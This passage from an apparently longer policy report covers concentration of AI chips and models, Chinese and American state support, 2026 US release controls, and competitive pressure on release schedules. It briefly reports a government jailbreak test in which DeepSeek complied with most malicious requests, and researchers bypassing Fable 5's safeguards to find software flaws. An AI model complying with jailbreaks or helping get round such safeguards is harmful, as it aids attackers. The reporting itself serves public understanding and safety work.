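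### Counting chips

Ownership of chips is more concentrated than the production of models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of which were in chips of its own design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any leading American company. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records, puts about 10 percent of the capacity delivered since 2022 in China and 72 percent in the United States.

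Use is a different matter, because an owner may rent its chips out or run advertising systems on them. Epoch AI published these estimates for five frontier labs in September 2026:

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% |
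| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% |

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 36 percent of the 17.1 million that chipmakers had sold. Some of those chips had not yet been installed. Epoch AI thinks that between 12 and 16 million were running, which would put the five labs' share of running chips between 38 and 51 percent. All these figures include chips used to serve customers as well as those used for research. In 2025 OpenAI divided its capacity about equally between the two.

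For these five labs, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

That is above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, but any group of five labs passes it, since even five of equal size would score 2,000. The score is the same as for 4.5 equal labs, so no lab dominated the others. It is also not very sensitive to errors in the estimates. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range, the index would rise only to about 2,450.

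The answer changes much more with the choice of market:

| Market | Index | Equal firms with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by the five labs, end of 2025 | 2,200 | 4.5 |
| Generative AI revenue, mid-2026 | at least 1,450 | at most 7 |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | at least 1,150 | at most 9 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 900 | 11 |
| All AI computing power in use, end of 2025 | at least 300 | at most 35 |

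The three minimums count only the largest firms, because nobody has published the shares of the rest. The last minimum is probably far too low, since Google and Meta also use many chips for search, advertising and social media.

The right market to measure depends on the question. The five labs suit a study of how today's leaders respond to one another, although Epoch AI chose them partly because it knows the American industry best and has yet to cover the Chinese labs. Chip ownership matters more for working out who else could join them. A company with millions of chips can start using them for frontier research within months, as Meta seems to have begun doing in late 2025, while a lab that rents chips can lose access to them.

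### How followers keep up

Other developers quickly match the leaders, which is the strongest evidence that frontier research is not simply concentrated in a few firms. By October 2024, nineteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4, INET counted 14 companies with models that beat the original version on popular tests. Competition had kept prices so low that, according to some observers, the leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models.

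Many of the followers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The lag is longer in some fields. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A hospital or start-up that can wait half a year therefore doesn't depend on the frontier labs for most purposes.

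The price of a given level of AI ability is also falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. This helps users more than companies trying to become frontier labs, which must still pay to train more capable models.

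Chinese companies are the most important newcomers. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025, DeepSeek four, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai three each, and MiniMax two. DeepSeek became famous for reporting a training cost of only $6 million, although that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Even so, a company that spends less than a tenth as much as Anthropic on research can evidently stay within months of the frontier. Followers can learn from what the leaders have shown to be possible, and the leaders pay for most of the failed experiments.

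The followers have caught up much more in ability than in income. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Customers may also choose the leaders for their reliability or out of habit, but the gap suggests that a lead of a few months is worth a lot of money. If so, the followers' success doesn't ease the race, because a leader that paused for half a year could lose most of the advantage that earns the money for its chips.

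### Which measures have moved

Chips and the revenue that pays for them have gathered in fewer hands, while the ability to build a good model has spread. The trends with usable figures are these:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models made by companies alone | a minority in 2012 | 92% in 2025 | more concentrated |
| AI chips owned by five American companies | 63% in early 2024 | 71% at the end of 2025 | more concentrated |
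| OpenAI's use, relative to all AI chips sold | about 7% at the end of 2024 | about 10% at the end of 2025 | more concentrated |
| Index for notable models, by organisation | about 850 for 2014–25 as a whole | about 900 in 2025 | little change |
| Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI | 33 in 2021 | 41 in 2024 | less concentrated in the United States |

The figures for chip ownership come from Epoch AI. The comparison of notable models is rough, because combining twelve years tends to lower the index. But Google produced nearly a quarter of notable models from 2014 to 2025 and only an eighth of those from 2025, so the most productive company's share has fallen even as universities have dropped out.

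Growing secrecy could make it harder for followers to keep up. In 2020 about as many notable models came with open training code as without it, but in 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. Open publication helped the labs of 2015 learn from one another, but today's leaders share less with newcomers.

The other is how fast the largest labs are acquiring chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's tripled, a 20 percent share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. Long before then, the two labs would be competing with every other user for chips, and their growth would depend on how fast manufacturers could make more.

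## State-backed labs and state support in China and the United States

Customers and investors pay for most frontier research, but governments in China and the United States also influence it. They set up labs, own shares in them, supply money or chips, buy their products and control what the labs may release. One government may do several of these at once, and each affects a lab's speed and safety work differently.

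### How state involvement changes a lab's incentives

A lab founded by a government does not rely on sales, so it can hold a model back or spend a year on safety research without losing the income that pays for its chips. Its speed depends on what officials want, and they can pressure it as much as any investor if they are anxious to catch up with another country.

A government that buys shares in a lab takes on part of the lab's losses. This can help the lab afford a delay, but it can also keep the lab in a race it would otherwise have to leave. If the same government regulates the lab, it may hesitate to punish a company it partly owns.

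Grants, cheap electricity and free computing time give a lab more resources to divide among customers, capability research and safety research. A general subsidy gives the lab no reason to spend a larger share on safety, although a government can make that a condition. Subsidies can also bring in new labs, and in Gan's model each added lab makes the others race harder.

When a government buys AI, it rewards developers for whatever its contracts specify. A military customer wants the newest model soon and wants it to work, so it has good reason to demand reliability and security tests. It has less reason to pay to reduce shared risks that fall mostly on other people.

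A government can change the race most directly by controlling model releases. In the earlier example of two labs, a law against releasing untested models would raise each lab's expected payoff from 32 to 50, because neither could win customers by skipping the test. The law would have to cover both labs, and the test would have to detect the danger. If officials instead decide case by case which models can be released, a lab may gain more from good relations with them than from a safer model.

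### China's 2017 plan and its laboratories

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set targets for the size of the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020 (about $22 billion at the time) and 1 trillion yuan in 2030. It also called for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025. Ministries and local governments had to find the projects and much of the money.

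Some of that money went to new laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry. Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in Shenzhen the same year, and Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020.

For a time these labs trained some of the world's largest models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3. That comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because it used only some of its weights for each token. Peng Cheng and the electronics company Huawei trained a model with 200 billion weights that year on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips. The strongest Chinese models now come from companies, though Shanghai AI Laboratory still publishes capable open-weight models, especially for science.

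| Lab | Origin and main backing | State-backed at the end of 2025 | At or near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of AI | City government and science ministry | Yes | No |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Provincial and city governments | Yes | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | City government | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Tsinghua University researchers; private and state investors | Yes, in part | Yes |
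| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | Listed company | No | Yes |
| ByteDance | Private company, owner of TikTok's Chinese sister app | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | Start-up; Alibaba, Tencent and venture funds | No | Yes |

Z.ai is the only lab in the table that is both state-backed and close to the frontier. In March 2025, state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) in it. That would pay for about eight months of computing power for research and training at the rate of spending Z.ai reported for 2025. The other four companies at the frontier grew on private money and are not state labs, though a single funding round could change that for any of the start-ups.

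The Chinese state's reach extends to private companies. State bodies hold 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of both Alibaba and ByteDance, and the ByteDance stake came with one of three seats on the subsidiary's board. These stakes bring in almost no money. They are probably meant to influence what the companies' platforms show, which makes them closer to control over releases than to investment.

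The Chinese state plays a larger role in AI research papers than in frontier models. Government institutions contributed 25.1 percent of China's AI research output, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*.

### Safety work in Chinese labs

China began to control releases three years before the United States did. Since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion has had to assess the chatbot's security and register with the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. Every company serving the Chinese public faces these rules, so none can get ahead by ignoring them. But the rules deal mainly with the content of a chatbot's answers, and give a lab much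 less reason to test whether a model could help build a weapon or evade human control.

Chinese companies have mostly responded to those dangers with promises. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) signed an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments on safety teams and testing. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from any of these three. It gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D-minus, while the best American companies got a C-plus. The grades depend heavily on what a company discloses, so a lab that tests in private would score badly.

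DeepSeek's models have also done poorly in direct safety tests. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but bias in its choice of questions is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The same month, DeepSeek published safety evaluations of its R1 model in the journal *Nature*.

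The most developed Chinese AI safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the state founded, and the consultancy Concordia AI. Published in July 2025, it sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. Developers have released much stronger models since these tests.

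This work fits the expectation that a lab without customers is freer to study safety. But it has a limited effect on the race, because the lab doesn't decide when DeepSeek or Moonshot releases a model. A government-backed standards committee listed loss of human control in its national framework of AI risks in September 2024 and expanded on it a year later, but the framework is guidance that companies don't have to follow to release a model.

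### American laboratories and defence contracts

The American counterparts of these state-founded labs are the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. They run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and use AI for physics, materials and weapons research, but they do not train frontier language models.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to join the national laboratories' computers and scientific data into one platform for AI-driven research. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that agreed to take part. Argonne National Laboratory plans a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would be very large for public science but would have only about a seventh of the computing capacity OpenAI was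 using at the end of 2025. The mission gives the companies data and scientific problems to work on, but it doesn't make them state-backed.

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. By July 2026 Anthropic was earning $200 million in little more than a day, so its agreement was small relative to its income.

The Pentagon's influence is much greater than these sums suggest. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts how the Pentagon then moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and has been defending that step in court. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Anthropic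 thus lost ground to a competitor after insisting on restrictions, much like the lab that tests alone in the two-lab example, although its restrictions concerned military use rather than testing before release.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum also forbids vendors to disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on unless the government approves. The rule protects soldiers from losing a tool mid-operation, but it could also delay a lab that discovers a dangerous fault and wants to withdraw its model at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the memorandum also requires adopted systems to be reliable and controllable.

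### Comparing the money

American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese ones attracted, according to the AI Index figures in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says this comparison probably understates China's total spending, because government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. These funds combine government capital with money from other investors, often state-owned companies, and buy shares in companies in industries that the government wants to develop.

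| Money counted | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in American AI companies | $285.9 billion | 2025 | $285.9 billion |
| Private investment in Chinese AI companies | $12.4 billion | 2025 | $12.4 billion |
| Chinese guidance funds' investment in AI firms | $184 billion | 2000–2023 | $7.7 billion |
| US government AI contracts and grants | $20.4 billion | 2013–2024 | $1.7 billion |

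The most obvious problem is that the guidance-fund figure covers 24 years and stops before 2025, so it excludes, for example, a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) that the government set up in January 2025. The yearly average is also a poor estimate for 2025, because the funds invested far more in some years than in others.

The figures also cover different kinds of money. Stanford HAI counts American public money as contracts and grants, most of which pay for a service or project and give the government no shares. A guidance fund buys part of a company and may get its money back. Private totals may overlap with those of the funds, because both kinds of investor can join the same funding round. "AI firm" is also a broad term. The guidance funds spread their money over more than 9,000 firms, at roughly $20 million each, and few of those have ever trained a large language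 model.

Figures for private investment leave out much of the funding for frontier research. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) describes a similar dataset that excludes companies' own research budgets, capital spending and all investment in listed firms. Google and Alibaba therefore barely appear in such data. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year, more than the private investment recorded for all of China.

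Despite these problems, the figures support the conclusion that American AI companies raise more from investors than Chinese ones do. If the guidance funds had spent their entire $184 billion in 2025, Chinese AI firms would have received about $196 billion from the funds and private investors together, still well below the American figure for private investment. The ratio of 23 to 1 does not measure how much more the United States spends on AI, and nobody has published a total for either country that includes loans, cheap power and companies' own money.

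### American control over releases in 2026

The American government now influences frontier labs mainly through its power over releases, and its rules are secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, reports that in October outsiders still could not establish which models the government's framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops labs from sharing models with other governments.

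The US policy of voluntary federal vetting for AI models began with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials drafted an order that reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model before its release. The administration's security and anti-regulation factions disagreed over this, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared such a policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

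He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has three steps:

- The National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
- The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
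- The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not impose mandatory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as proof that the administration had little desire to regulate AI.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department, which also restricts exports of advanced chips, ordered the company to block every foreign national from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

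The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filter the company then trained, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

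If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the withdrawal removed little danger, because an attacker could have used another model, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The episode gave every lab a reason to strengthen its safeguards against hacking before launching a model. It may also have given labs a reason to look for flaws in competitors' models, since Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Such searches could improve safety, unless labs become less willing to share what they find about their own models.

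While Anthropic's models were still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this should not become "the long-term default". The request delayed the general release by 13 days, to 9 July, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

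Critics consider this a licensing system in effect. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, argues in an article also by Conner that a request is hardly voluntary two weeks after the government has taken a competitor's product off the market. In the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Government records give the critics some support. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of documents that officials refused to release in a lawsuit. The index lists 28 messages telling labs which partners they could give early access to a model, and a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

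In those messages, officials go beyond giving advice and clear the recipients of unreleased models, though the messages don't show that every new model needs permission. The government has shown it can stop a release but has not published a standard that a lab could meet in advance. If all labs had to pass a known test, none could gain an advantage by skipping it. An unpredictable test mainly rewards labs that keep officials informed and friendly. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large companies have read the framework, while the administration largely left out open-source developers. Small labs may therefore find it harder to enter, which would increase concentration.

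The review is also narrow, because the order defines covered models by their hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against attacks. A lab that wants a quick review has reason to move safety staff to cybersecurity. The 30-day window comes before a release to partners, so the order sets no deadline for showing officials a model that a lab uses only internally. The lab could use that model to speed up its own research for months before any review began.

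## How competition between companies shortens development cycles

Governments can delay a model's release, but companies still choose most release dates themselves, and they consider what their competitors are doing. When a competitor releases a new model, a lab can lose customers and staff, its investors can become worried, and its chip contracts can become harder to pay for. The new model can also help the competitor build its next one sooner.

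### Customers

Many business customers can change AI suppliers by editing a line or two of code, and have good reason to keep comparing prices. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) tested it as a coding agent, a system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Neon scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 but cost $6.86 a task, compared with $12.61 for Opus and $15.47 for Fable. A company running 1,000 such tasks a day would save $5,750 daily by switching from Opus to Neon.

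A model rarely leads its competitors for long. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general index at launch. By August 2026, six months after Gemini 3.1 Pro launched, Google's best models were about 15 points behind the leaders. If a finished model would lead for four months, a lab that waits a month to release it loses a quarter of the time it could sell the best model available. The lab can most easily save that month between the end of training and the release, when staff test the model, fix its faults and write its documentation.

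Customers also have less time to use a model before it is replaced. Google's release notes for developers show that it released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. A business that built a product on 3.7 Flash therefore had at most eight weeks before its requests went to a different model.

Some customers would rather wait for a safer model. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that businesses and governments will be more risk-averse than consumers, who often know too little to judge a model's safety. A lab that sells mainly to banks may therefore gain by testing its models for longer, at least for faults a bank would notice.

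### Investors and the Anthropic share offering

A lab that falls behind may find it harder to raise money. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had yet gone public, faced pressure to keep offering slightly better models to justify their expected valuations. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years, an amount the labs can recoup only by earning a profit.

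On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, which the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 27 times its annual rate of revenue at the end of July. Investors pay that much only if they expect sales to keep growing very fast. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by 4 December. That recovery added more than $650 billion to the company's value, although there is no evidence that a model release caused it.

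The offering could also make it easier for Anthropic to wait. The proceeds would pay for about two years of computing power and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate of spending. But they would cover only about 15 percent of the $542 billion or more it has committed to computing power, so it still depends on rapid growth. Managers whose wealth is in shares also lose money immediately when there is a delay, and the share price never reflects the benefit of avoiding an accident.

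### Chips and staff

A lab that rents chips keeps paying for them when a model is delayed. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX would come to $3.75 billion over a three-month delay, though Anthropic could still use the chips to serve older models or run other experiments.

In August 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and the company restricted where staff could run it. According to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. Because a lab can move most of the chips to other models, a delay to one model mainly costs it the extra revenue that model would have earned. Long contracts add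 to the pressure. A lab that has agreed to pay for far more chips next year needs a product by then that brings in far more money, so it has less time to study one model before it starts training the next.

Competitors also recruit each other's researchers, who take unpublished ideas with them. A lab that expects to lose people has a reason to use an idea quickly, and a successful release helps it keep them. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody has published data connecting departures to release dates. Access to the best internal models may now matter to recruits as much as access to chips. OpenAI asked 101 staff how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

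### Using the newest model to build the next one

A lab can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside has access to it. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents could complete, without further human help, the research tasks that staff gave them. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Staff also changed which tasks they handed over, so better models explain only part of the rise.

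AI agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop".

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily. The median researcher used about $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. This is two doublings in about two months, in line with the monthly doubling Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. However, spending measures effort rather than results. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had more chips than before, which may explain some of the increase.

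METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated rate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models, and the study had no control group.

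Because of competition, outsiders can't check much of the evidence about the speed of AI development. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, saying the confidential details might help its competitors work faster.

When staff work faster, the lab's overall progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, but guesses that five times would be enough. If that guess is right, Anthropic may already be close to doubling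 its progress, since the gain it reported was nearly fivefold.

The feedback makes a small lead more valuable. Suppose Lab A gets a model that speeds up its research 1.9 times, and Lab B gets an equally good one four weeks later. In those four weeks, A makes what used to be 7.6 weeks of progress. B is still four weeks behind by the calendar, because it now works at the same speed, but the difference between the two labs' models, which is what customers see, has nearly doubled. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the difference would be 5.6 weeks of progress at the old rate. B can narrow the gap by copying what A publishes, so A also gains by keeping its methods secret.

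A lab can spend the time that agents save on longer tests instead of an earlier release, but it then loses ground to competitors that don't do the same. OpenAI's leaders evidently see this problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company described its faster research on the same September weekend that its chief scientist, Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down.

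### How often the labs release models

If these pressures are strong, the gaps between releases should have shortened. The first table lists the main models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released to the public in 2023, 2025 and early 2026. It includes public previews but not small models, open-weight models or models released only to selected partners. The 2026 column stops on 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, because after that date officials as well as companies influenced when models came out.

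| Lab | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) |
| Anthropic | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Claude 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) |
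| Google | Bard (21 Mar), PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 2.5 Flash (17 Apr), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3 Flash (17 Dec) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.5 Flash (19 May) |

The second table gives the number of days from each release to the next and counts each gap in the year it ended. A year's first gap usually starts with the last release of the year before. For 2023, OpenAI's first gap starts with ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Anthropic and Google had no earlier public model to count from. For 2025, the first gaps start with OpenAI's o1 on 5 December 2024, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024. The median is the middle gap, or the average of the middle two.

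| Lab | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 104, 237; median 170.5 | 84, 46, 2, 113, 97, 29; median 65 | 56, 28, 49; median 49 |
| Anthropic | 119, 133; median 126 | 125, 87, 75, 55, 56; median 75 | 73, 12, 58, 42, 12; median 42 |
| Google | 50, 210; median 130 | 56, 48, 23, 215, 29; median 48 | 64, 89; median 76.5 |

All three labs released models much more often in 2025 than in 2023. The change from 2025 to 2026 is less clear. Anthropic sped up and Google slowed down, while OpenAI's result depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, counts as a main release. Without it, OpenAI's median gap between releases in 2026 is 66.5 days, slightly longer than in 2025. Google's figure also depends on whether preview or stable release dates are used. Google Cloud dates the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17 June 2025, twelve weeks after the public preview, and with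 stable dates Google's 2025 median would be about 130 days.

Google released models faster after the cut-off. It released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash 23 days later and 3.8 Flash 20 days after that. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October. Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, an average gap of at most about 16 days. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Neon scored only one point higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Gemini 4 Carbon, another of the four, but was cheaper and faster.

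### New base models and updates

Such small steps suggest a simpler explanation for the shorter gaps. An update can reuse an existing base model and change only the post-training, which is quicker and cheaper than building a new base. If labs have learned to get more out of each base, they can release more models without any pressure from competitors.

OpenAI's record up to the spring of 2026 fits this explanation well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* notes that GPT-4o was the base for o1, o3 and o4-mini. It suggests that GPT-5.5, which Brockman called the result of two years of research, could be the base for later models. OpenAI rarely says which models share a base, but if GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 each had a new one, the gaps between them were about 14, 10 and 14 months. On that assumption, new bases did not come any faster,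 and the extra releases were updates to existing ones.

Google's release speed also varied by model. It shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days, but its larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June and had still not appeared by early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Competition had not made the larger model arrive on time, even though the delay embarrassed Google and Meta's AI chief joked about it in public.

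Technical change also helps explain the pace of development. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024 and roughly coincides with greater use of reinforcement learning and the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Every lab could use those methods regardless of what its competitors did.

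More recent releases fit this pattern less well. OpenAI's staff credited Codex, its coding agent, with helping to produce key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. If OpenAI used those insights in a new pre-training run, it went from one base model to the next in less than seven months. Anthropic may also have introduced a larger base model in April 2026, since *Over eight months of progress in two* cites leaked information that Anthropic's Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier above Opus. According to the article, the jump in ability may be temporary if later models return to the earlier trend in compute.

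The gaps between model releases shortened between 2023 and 2025, probably mostly because updates became cheaper. Lower costs allow a lab to release a model every few weeks but don't explain why it chooses to. Each release takes staff time and annoys customers who have to adapt their products, so a company without competitors could save up its improvements and release them twice a year. Showing that competition affects the timing requires a case where a lab changed its plans because of a competitor.

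### Changes of schedule after a competitor's release

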